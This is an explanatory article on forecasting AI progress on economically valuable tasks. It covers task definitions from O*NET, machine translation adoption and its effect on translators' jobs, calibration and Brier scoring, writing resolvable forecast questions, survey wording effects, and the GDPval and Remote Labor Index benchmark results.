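# Forecasting near-term progress of narrow AI in economically valuable tasks

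## Narrow AI, paid tasks and what can be forecast

Forecasting near-term progress of narrow AI means predicting when, and how well, AI systems will do particular kinds of paid work, such as driving a taxi, reading a medical scan or translating a manual. The near term runs from a few months to about three years ahead. An economically valuable task is a piece of work that someone pays for and whose result a client or employer would accept. Tidying a client's spreadsheet therefore counts, but answering a quiz question does not, however hard the question is.

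Forecasters disagree about how fast to expect change because past predictions have missed in both directions. AI systems have beaten most recent forecasts of their test scores, but several products, including driverless taxis, reached customers years later than their makers had promised.

### What counts as narrow AI

"Narrow" used to describe how engineers built a system. They collected examples of one task, labelled with the right answers, and trained a model to reproduce those answers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes this method, supervised learning, as almost the only one used for task-specific systems. General-purpose systems learn patterns from large and varied data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as performing a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. A company that wants its complaints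 sorted no longer needs a model trained for that task and can instead write an instruction to a language model.

AI systems are hard to sort into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues (2023) gave protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow capability. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies models of this kind as general-purpose, since researchers can adapt them to predict how proteins interact or where small molecules bind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the two categories with five levels, from an agent that masters a single game to one that can do every human cognitive task. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to the textbook definition of narrow AI, "one task or domain", because calling a language model narrow on the ground that it "only does language" makes the word "domain" meaningless. Its own test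 is whether the system or people do the adapting when circumstances change. By that test, most large general models are still narrow, because people adapt them.

A forecaster can avoid settling this argument by applying the word "narrow" to the test instead of the machine. Narrow AI is then an AI system judged on one task or a small family of tasks, whether engineers built it for that task or someone applied a general model to it. This definition covers nearly every AI system, so the description of the task has to be precise. Somebody still has to adapt the system by writing the instructions, supplying the glossary and checking the result, and any cost estimate should include that labour.

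General models have also changed what a forecaster needs to know. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, observes that the cost of building narrow tools once limited their use to organisations with money and a clearly scoped problem. A forecaster could therefore ask who had the data and who would pay. Now a single new model can shift results on hundreds of tasks, including some its developer never considered, so forecasting errors on different tasks are correlated. Someone who underrates the next general model will probably underestimate progress in software repair and translation at the same time.

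### From occupations to tasks

Forecasting progress task by task requires a list of tasks, usually taken from O\*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each linked to a single occupation. According to its release log, *What's New?* (2026), O\*NET has detailed data on 923 occupations, which works out to about twenty tasks each. For 912 of these occupations, the data come from people who do the job or from occupational experts. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67 per cent and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0; otherwise it is "supplemental".

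O*NET's *Interpreters and Translators* page lists 17 tasks. One is to read written material and rewrite it in another language. Others include compiling terminology, checking with authors that a translation keeps the original meaning, training other translators, travelling with tourists and agreeing fees with clients. A program that translated written material perfectly would still not do most of these tasks.

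O\*NET's task entries still need work before anyone can forecast with them. The rewriting task covers legal documents, scientific works and news reports, although AI might handle news reports long before clients would trust it with contracts. Counting tasks is also a poor way to measure economic value. O\*NET collects ratings of importance, relevance and frequency, so even if AI can do nine of an occupation's seventeen tasks, those tasks don't necessarily take half the hours or earn half the pay.

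### Four things a forecast can be about

Even for a clearly defined task, a forecast can concern any of four quantities. The table lists each with the corresponding question about translating a product manual.

| Target | Meaning | Question about the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do in a test, whatever it costs and whether or not anyone uses it | Can a system produce a translation that a reviewer would publish? |
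| Cost against human labour | What the finished job costs with the system, including people's time for checking and correcting, compared with the cost without it | Is the manual cheaper to translate with the system, corrections included? |
| Adoption | How much people use the system in ordinary work or daily life | What share of translation businesses use it? |
| Effect on output or employment | The change in how much work gets done, how many people do it and what they earn | How many translators have work, and at what rates? |

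In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out that predictions about AI and the economy are unavoidably "joint forecasts" of capability and of its spread. To separate the two, they gave economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all those that take five days. They asked respondents to treat the scenarios as descriptions of capability and to remember that regulation or social norms might delay use. On average, economists gave a combined probability of 61.4 per cent to the moderate and rapid scenarios.

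That number needs careful interpretation because an ability counted as achieved only if an AI system had it as cheaply and as reliably as a human. A system that passed a test at enormous expense would not fulfill the scenario.

In the same survey, most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less came from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. The finding concerns national economies up to 2050, and the balance may well be different for a single task over three years.

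### A product manual, from 1966 to 2025

The early promise of machine translation had faded by 1966, when a critical report from the US committee ALPAC virtually ended American research in the field for more than a decade, according to *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001). Developers then turned to systems that translated technical documents with human help.

One customer, Xerox, used a program called Systran to translate service and training documents into five languages (Ruffino 1982, *Coping with Machine Translation*). Xerox's technical writers first had to write in Multinational Customized English, a limited vocabulary with rules against ambiguity, and people corrected the output. Ruffino, who worked at Xerox, reports a "five-to-one gain in translation time for most texts" but does not explain how the company measured it. According to NASA's *Information Technology*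 (1981), which presents Systran as a commercial spin-off of the Apollo–Soyuz mission, the program raised a translator's output five to eight times. By about 1981, then, the capability had arrived if the bar was a usable draft of a manual written specially for the machine, but not if it was a finished manual from ordinary English.

Good evidence on cost came almost thirty years later. *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) reports a trial at Autodesk, a software company that wanted to know how much money machine translation would save on its ordinary product texts. Plitt and Masselot drew a random sample of the new text due for translation in 2009 and hired twelve translators for two days, but later discarded the work of one. Each translator translated some texts from scratch and corrected machine drafts of others, while software timed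 every sentence. Correcting was faster for everyone, by 20 to 131 per cent. Words per hour rose by 74 per cent on average, which saves 43 per cent of the time (1 − 1/1.74). Reviewers who did not know which texts had started as machine drafts flagged more mistakes in the texts translated from scratch. Autodesk then put the system into production.

The trial was better than most, but it had two weaknesses. The researchers excluded sentences that had taken more than five minutes, which made up 1.6 per cent of the sentences but 22 per cent of the recorded time, so the true saving could be somewhat different. The saving also depended on free software and a large stock of the company's own past translations. Plitt and Masselot remark that a commercial system would have had difficulty recovering its cost. The costs and savings would also have been different in 2010 for a company without such a stock.

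Adoption lagged further. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* (Lesznyák, 2026) collects results from the European Language Industry Survey, in which more than 30 per cent of professional translation businesses used machine translation in 2023, 40 per cent in 2024 and above 50 per cent in 2025. These shares cover all kinds of text, so the figure for manuals alone may be higher. A trade report found that 38.63 per cent of its respondents used the technology in 2014, but its sample was different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Popular and academic estimates put use above 50 per cent in 2023, some twenty points higher than the survey found, so experts and the public misjudged even current use.

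Half of professional businesses, then, were using machine translation about 44 years after Xerox and 15 years after the Autodesk trial.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more after it became an app in 2010. In an essay, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. The effect probably came early because the app's users were often translators' customers. Surveys of translation businesses miss people who use a free app instead of commissioning a translation, and so they also miss the lost commissions.

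Official forecasts missed much of this. In October 2017 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for interpreters and translators would grow 18 per cent, from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. Slator also reported the Bureau's estimate for 2023, about 78,300, which looked close to the projected path. But the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* page now gives 73,900 for 2025 and projects only 75,400 for 2035. The Bureau's explanation is that many of these jobs are hard to automate fully because computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases.

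Headcount doesn't show the change in pay. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, one translator reports that agencies cut per-word rates by about half when they moved translators to correcting machine output, and another says a subtitling agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. If correction saved 43 per cent of the time, as at Autodesk, a 50 per cent cut would still lower hourly earnings by about 12 per cent. Some of the translators interviewed say careful correction is harder than translating, in which case they lose more. The interviews are not a representative sample, but the article also cites an index in which new translation projects on online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) finds that the lower-value parts of the market are under threat, while technology-related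 jobs in the language industry look healthy.

### Median, interval, probability and date

A usable forecast names a quantity or an event and includes the forecaster's uncertainty about it. Suppose a forecaster predicts the share of professional translation businesses that will report using machine translation in the 2027 edition of the European survey. Her median is 64 per cent, meaning she thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below that figure. Her 80 per cent interval runs from 54 to 74 per cent, meaning she thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the result will fall inside that range. She can also express the same beliefs as the probability of an event, such as a 70 per cent chance that the share will exceed 60 per cent.

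A forecaster can fix the date, as here, or predict it. If asked when the share will first reach 75 per cent, she might give a median of 2028 and an interval from 2027 to 2033. She gives the event an even chance of happening by the median date. Intervals for dates are usually lopsided like this, because an event can be delayed by many years but cannot happen in the past.

Published predictions often lack one of these parts. The Bureau's forecast of 80,300 jobs had a date and a number but no interval, so we can measure how far off it was but can't tell whether the miss should have surprised the Bureau. Lesznyák reports that 43 per cent of respondents to the 2025 survey thought AI may eventually replace translators, an opinion that can never turn out wrong because of the words "may" and "eventually". Ruffino made the opposite mistake in 1982, writing that the human factor in translation "is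 not replaceable, and never will be", a claim that events could refute but never confirm.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70 per cent of the events she gives a 70 per cent chance should happen. A single event can't show whether she is well calibrated, because a 70 per cent forecast may have been sensible even if the event didn't happen.

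The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between a forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the translation share exceeds 60 per cent in 2027, the forecaster's 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, her forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way, and complete certainty about the wrong outcome scores 1.

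Averaged over many forecasts, the score rewards honesty. Suppose an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

She cannot control the term q(1 − q), and the other term is smallest when she states exactly what she believes. If q is 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70 per cent and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90. But calibration alone is not enough for a good score. If half of all events happen, a person who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Someone who can sort the same events into a group that happens 90 per cent of the time and a group that happens 10 per cent of the time, and forecasts those rates, averages 0.09.

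A short track record is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If ten independent events each have a true probability of 70 per cent, between five and nine of them will happen in about 92 cases out of 100, so a forecaster with five hits and one with nine may be equally skilled. Track records on AI tasks are weaker evidence still, because ten forecasts made in the same month may all depend on how good the next general model is, and would then amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

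## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

To compute a Brier score, someone has to decide whether the outcome was 1 or 0. Resolution criteria are the written rules for that decision. They specify what counts as the event, the deadline, and which source determines whether it happened. Without them, two people can agree on the wording of a forecast and discover only after the deadline that they had predicted different things.

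The claim "AI will do freelance design work by 2028" is too vague to forecast. It is presumably already true if selling one AI-made logo counts, and almost certainly false if it means that clients will stop hiring human designers altogether. To put a probability on it, a forecaster has to choose a target, a measure, a threshold, a date, a judge, and a rule for what happens if the measure changes.

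### Six choices about freelance design

The other choices depend on whether the claim concerns capability, cost, adoption or designers' employment. A forecaster who cares about capability still needs to choose one that somebody will test. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do the task within a year "if they chose to". That is a sensible definition of capability, but a question that uses it is very hard to settle with a no, since a lab that never tried might have succeeded.

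She could use the automation rate as the measure, which is the share of commissioned projects on which reviewers judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's. She also has to fix which projects count and how many tries the system gets. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), a survey about test scores and other signs of AI progress, set such limits for two benchmarks. Its question on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, counted only the tasks published in August 2024, in case the benchmark's makers replaced some later. Its question on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, allowed one attempt at each. This ruled out a score of 71.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model, which came from the best of five attempts. A single attempt is closer to real work, where an engineer fixing a bug usually has no hidden answer key for picking the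 best of five repairs.

The threshold here specifies how good a design must be and how many designs must be that good. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), experienced workers judged AI output on text-based tasks against a low bar, "minimally sufficient". By the third quarter of 2025, models met it more than 70 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The share that matched a good professional would presumably be lower, so using the 70 per cent figure to forecast a question that requires parity would be too optimistic.

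"By 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. The deadline can also apply to the system's release, the test or the publication of the result, which may be months apart. Published results change, too. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the year-end score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 66.3 per cent at first and 72.6 per cent after an update. The answer to a question asking whether the score would reach 70 per cent would have changed from no to yes after the question was settled.

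Deciding how a question will be judged mostly means choosing the source that will settle it. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) is a good example, because the forecasting site named the leaderboard, the column to read and the day forecasting would close. Sources that look interchangeable may give different results. OpenAI measured o3 at about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Epoch AI's highest score for it was about 18.7 per cent.

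The finished design question might have these rules:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Target | Capability. Price and actual use do not matter. |
| Measure | Automation rate on 100 logo, brochure and packaging jobs that clients bought on one online marketplace in 2026. The organiser draws the jobs at random and keeps them private. The AI system gets the freelancer's brief and files, one attempt, and no human help. |
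| Threshold | On at least 50 jobs, two of three working designers, who do not know which design is whose, rate the AI's design at least as good as the freelancer's. |
| Date | The system is on public sale by 31 December 2027. The organiser publishes the result by 31 March 2028 and ignores later corrections. |
| Judge | The organiser, using the designers' written ratings. |
| If the measure fails | A university lab, named in advance, runs the test on the same files by 30 June 2028. If it cannot, the question is void and nobody receives a score. |

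People can settle this question, but it covers less than the original claim. Freelancers also talk to clients, revise their work and sometimes talk a client out of a bad idea, none of which the test measures. The forecaster can capture some of this by adding a question about how many design jobs clients post on the same marketplace.

A small change to the quality threshold can reverse the outcome. Suppose the designers find 64 of the AI's 100 designs good enough for a client to accept, but only 31 at least as good as the freelancer's. The question resolves no under the parity rule in the table, but it would resolve yes under a rule that required 50 acceptable designs. Someone who put 80 per cent on "AI will do freelance design work" would get a Brier score of 0.64 under the parity rule and 0.04 under the acceptance rule. The acceptance rule suits a café that wants a cheap menu, and the parity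 rule suits a company choosing a logo for the next twenty years, but a probability estimated for one rule can't be used for the other.

### How wording moves the answer

Wording also changes what people predict, even when the event hardly changes. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, defining high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They defined full automation of labour as the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concerned feasibility, not adoption.

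Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 per cent in 2047 for every task, but not until 2116 for every occupation.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey, even though machines that beat people at every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. An occupation consists largely of tasks, as O\*NET's list for translators illustrates. The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest round. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, published that round in September 2026.

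| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. If both questions describe the same event, the gap comes purely from wording, but respondents may see occupations and tasks as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for a job they expected to be among the last to go. That order seems likely to push answers later, because a person who has just pictured the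 hardest job to automate will probably be cautious about all jobs, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains.

Answers also depend on whether respondents supply the year or the probability. Half of them received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and gave a year for each. The 50 per cent date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the fixed-years group and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group. Consistent beliefs should produce the same date either way, and the published date of 2047 combines the two. For a question about a paid task, an organiser can ask half the respondents how likely the event is by the end of 2027 and the other half by what year it will be 50 per cent likely to have happened. The difference between the two groups' answers roughly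 measures how much the wording matters.

Background facts are also part of a question's wording. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 per cent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who extrapolated from the survey's figure therefore started ten percentage points too low.

### The LEAP scenario question

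The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. One of its questions offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by 2030, similar to those that Karger and colleagues gave to economists. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario.

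Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the mistake of treating a predicted share of votes as a probability, and titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained it in detail. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote, for example, may be nearly certain that the candidate will win the election.

titotal's numbers, slightly adapted, show how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards the average, so her best answer is

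0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 per cent.

If the institute had scored by absolute error, her best answer would have been 20 per cent, the more likely of the two vote shares. Neither number is the 23 per cent she believes.

Few people do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and the scenario question alone ran to three and a half pages. One respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted he had misread it. titotal concludes that some panelists probably gave vote shares and others gave probabilities, and nobody can now tell who did which. Bouchard also complained that the report left out the words "best matching", so readers might think that experts expected the whole scenario to come true. Bouchard's other complaint was that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which might have pulled every answer towards faster progress.

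Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy, who worked on the report, defended asking panelists to predict their peers' votes. They wanted to check the panel's accuracy later, and people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true but can still count votes. They also trusted the panel as a whole more than any single expert. Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens. Asking him to predict his peers' votes separates his opinion from the group's and lets the institute reward him for accuracy. Karger added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

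titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, but pointed out that one number cannot reveal both what a respondent expects of AI and what she expects of the panel. Someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel may give the same answer as someone who thinks the panelists will vote at random. The proposed remedy was to ask for the probability directly and add a question that the institute can score, such as the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. This seems clearly better, since it costs the respondent one more answer and keeps the accuracy check.

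The institute changed its text to match the question, and it now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario fits best. But we still don't know what each respondent thought the question meant, so the 23 per cent remains weak evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

### When the measure changes or disappears

A well-worded question can still fail if someone else controls the measure. Binksmith and colleagues used OpenAI's preparedness scorecard, on which the company rated its models from Low to Critical for several dangerous capabilities. One question in their survey, which closed in January 2025, was whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, a model that scored High or above on persuasion before safeguards were applied.

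On 15 April, OpenAI changed the risk categories it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI addresses persuasion through other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and finds it unconvincing. Epoch AI lists the outcome of the persuasion forecast as "N/A (Category removed)", so the median forecast of 40 per cent never received a score.

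Read literally, the question should have resolved no instead of being voided, because OpenAI had reported no such score by the deadline. The choice of rule changes the right forecast. Let w be the chance that the company drops the category before any model scores High, and h the chance of a High score if it keeps the category. The right forecast is h if withdrawal voids the question and (1 − w)h if withdrawal counts as no. With h at 40 per cent and w at 25 per cent, the forecasts are 40 and 30 per cent. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, the same question on a public forecasting site, shows a forecast of 15 per cent. Some forecasters there may have counted withdrawal as no, but they were a different crowd, possibly forecasting at a different time, so the gap is weak evidence of that.

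Other questions about the scorecard were easier to settle. Models had already reached Medium on cybersecurity and autonomy before April, so both of those questions had resolved yes. The question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was harder. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to call it ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks. Epoch AI nevertheless lists it as a yes, and judges that a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the old definition of High. Epoch AI could make that judgement because the category had a written definition and a close successor, whereas persuasion had no successor.

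More often a measure changes without disappearing. A July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so scores from before and after the update are hard to compare. The question on RE-Bench specified its original seven machine-learning research problems, but the score that settled it covered only five. Binksmith and colleagues also asked about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, chosen because their income came almost wholly from AI. After xAI bought the social network X, the organisers had to plan to estimate which part of xAI's revenue still counted.

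The author of a question about a fixed test can keep a private copy of the tasks in case the test is withdrawn. The author can't do this with a company's own scorecard, so they have to name a substitute in advance or state whether the question resolves as "no" or is voided if the company withdraws the scorecard.

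## Testing AI systems on paid work

Forecasts of AI capability usually start from test scores, so errors in the scores carry over into the forecasts. Two tests published in 2025 were designed to measure AI performance on paid work across many occupations, and their results differed widely. In OpenAI's GDPval, expert graders judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's almost half the time. In the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best system matched the professional on one project in forty.

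### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. In each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. To identify these, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label every O\*NET task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of it, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists, with combined earnings of about $3 trillion a year.

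People with an average of 14 years' experience in each occupation wrote the tasks, and the researchers accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, slide deck or spreadsheet, both based on real work. At least three reviewers checked every task. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. The median published task takes a professional five hours. The mean is less certain, because the paper gives 9.5 hours in one table and 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in its cost calculation.

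To score a model on the published tasks, the researchers gave an expert from the same occupation the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them the professional's, and asked the expert to rank the work. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so a model's score rests on 1,980 judgements. The graders could sometimes guess whose work they were judging, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude's answers often used the first person, and Grok's occasionally contained the name Grok.

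The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work better than the professional's, though some published figures also count ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6 per cent, counting ties. If some comparisons end in ties, a model equal to the professionals should score above 50 per cent on that measure. Counting only wins, OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o to 35.2 per cent for o3 and 39.0 per cent for GPT-5. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the systems available in late 2026.

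Many of the losses were narrow. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. About 29 per cent of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23 per cent, the new expert preferred the model's work. If GPT-5 won 39 per cent of comparisons and its work was unusable in 29 per cent of the rest, then at most about 18 per cent of all its work was unfit for use. A forecaster using this test could therefore start near 40 per cent for a question about beating professionals and near 80 per cent for a question about acceptable work.

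The average also hides large differences between sectors. The strongest models approached parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Each occupation has only five published tasks, so its score is too noisy to support a forecast. The published tasks touch only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the paper counts, or 14 per cent. They leave out physical work and anything that needs private data, specialised company software or conversation with colleagues.

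### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started with the 64 job categories on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. The researchers removed categories of work that needs physical presence (such as local photography), that takes months to show results (such as improving a website's search ranking), or that reviewers couldn't judge in a web browser. They advertised for freelancers in the other 43 categories and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. They checked and cleaned 550 samples, which left 240 projects in 23 categories. Of these, 207 came through Upwork, and the rest were unusual jobs from elsewhere.

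Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different centre stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took over 100 hours, which raises the mean to 28.9 hours and $633.

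Three reviewers compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, knowing which is which, and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. Each reviewer grades it as failing, matching the freelancer's or exceeding it, and the majority decides. The automation rate counts work that matches or exceeds the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

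At the launch in October 2025, the best system was Manus, a commercial AI agent that works through a job in many steps using software tools. It completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent, and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects each and GPT-5 completed four. Reviewers found poor quality in 46 per cent of the deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted or unusable files in 18 per cent. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, reports and data collected from websites.

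A pass rate near zero doesn't measure how close the failed work came to passing, so Mazeika and colleagues also had reviewers compare AI systems with each other and computed Elo scores. In this rating system, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. They set the freelancers' score at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. Newer models generally ranked above older ones, so the work was improving even though clients would still have rejected nearly all of it.

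Mazeika and colleagues report that reviewers agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether a project passed. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because almost every project failed. Two reviewers who each accepted 3 per cent of deliverables at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, which is when the judgements will matter more.

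### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

The best score had more than quadrupled by July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three new models: 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 10 November the record was 41.3 per cent, according to the copy of the ranking in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article.

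Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the other official leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals, but a reader can estimate them from the number of projects. The table treats the 240 projects as a random sample of similar freelance work, which is only roughly true.

| Result | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
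| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

The step from Manus to Opus 4.6 could easily be luck. The later steps are too large for that.

Several reports of the July results, including the newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent now. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The earlier score therefore represents 35 successes out of 218, and would have been 14.6 per cent if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects. The current score corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so the Center probably finished the remaining projects later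 and found three more successes.

In the November ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 came second to Fable 5.2, passing 21.3 per cent of projects, and GPT-6 Astra passed 20.8 per cent, one project fewer. A forecast for the best available system would therefore start at twice the level of a forecast for the second-best.

Even a record score on one test does not guarantee good work on other tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

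### Why the two tests disagree

In 2025, GPT-5 won 39.0 per cent of its comparisons in GDPval, not counting ties, and passed 1.7 per cent of projects in the Remote Labor Index, counting ties. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI and the economy, attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. That seems right, though the possible causes are worth considering separately.

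Task length can explain only part of the gap between results on the index and on GDPval, and perhaps very little of it. The median project in the index takes 11.5 hours, compared with five for a GDPval task. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. But when the Center for AI Safety sorted the index's projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, the pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Every model can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person transcribes quickly, while a model may finish hours' worth of digital art or code in minutes.

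The type of work probably explains more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They built their own index around the rest of the freelance market, with much more design, architecture, video, audio and 3D modelling. The projects that AI systems passed in 2025 were largely similar to GDPval tasks, or consisted of a single sound or image. By November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen, systems still had the most trouble with jobs with many files that must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side.

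File formats affect how well AI systems do paid work. A model can write a report as text, but it can't complete an architecture project without operating drawing software, looking at the result and correcting it. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because systems couldn't check their own visual work. GDPval also includes formats other than plain text. GPT-5 did better than Claude on its plain text tasks, while Claude was strongest on slides, spreadsheets and PDF files.

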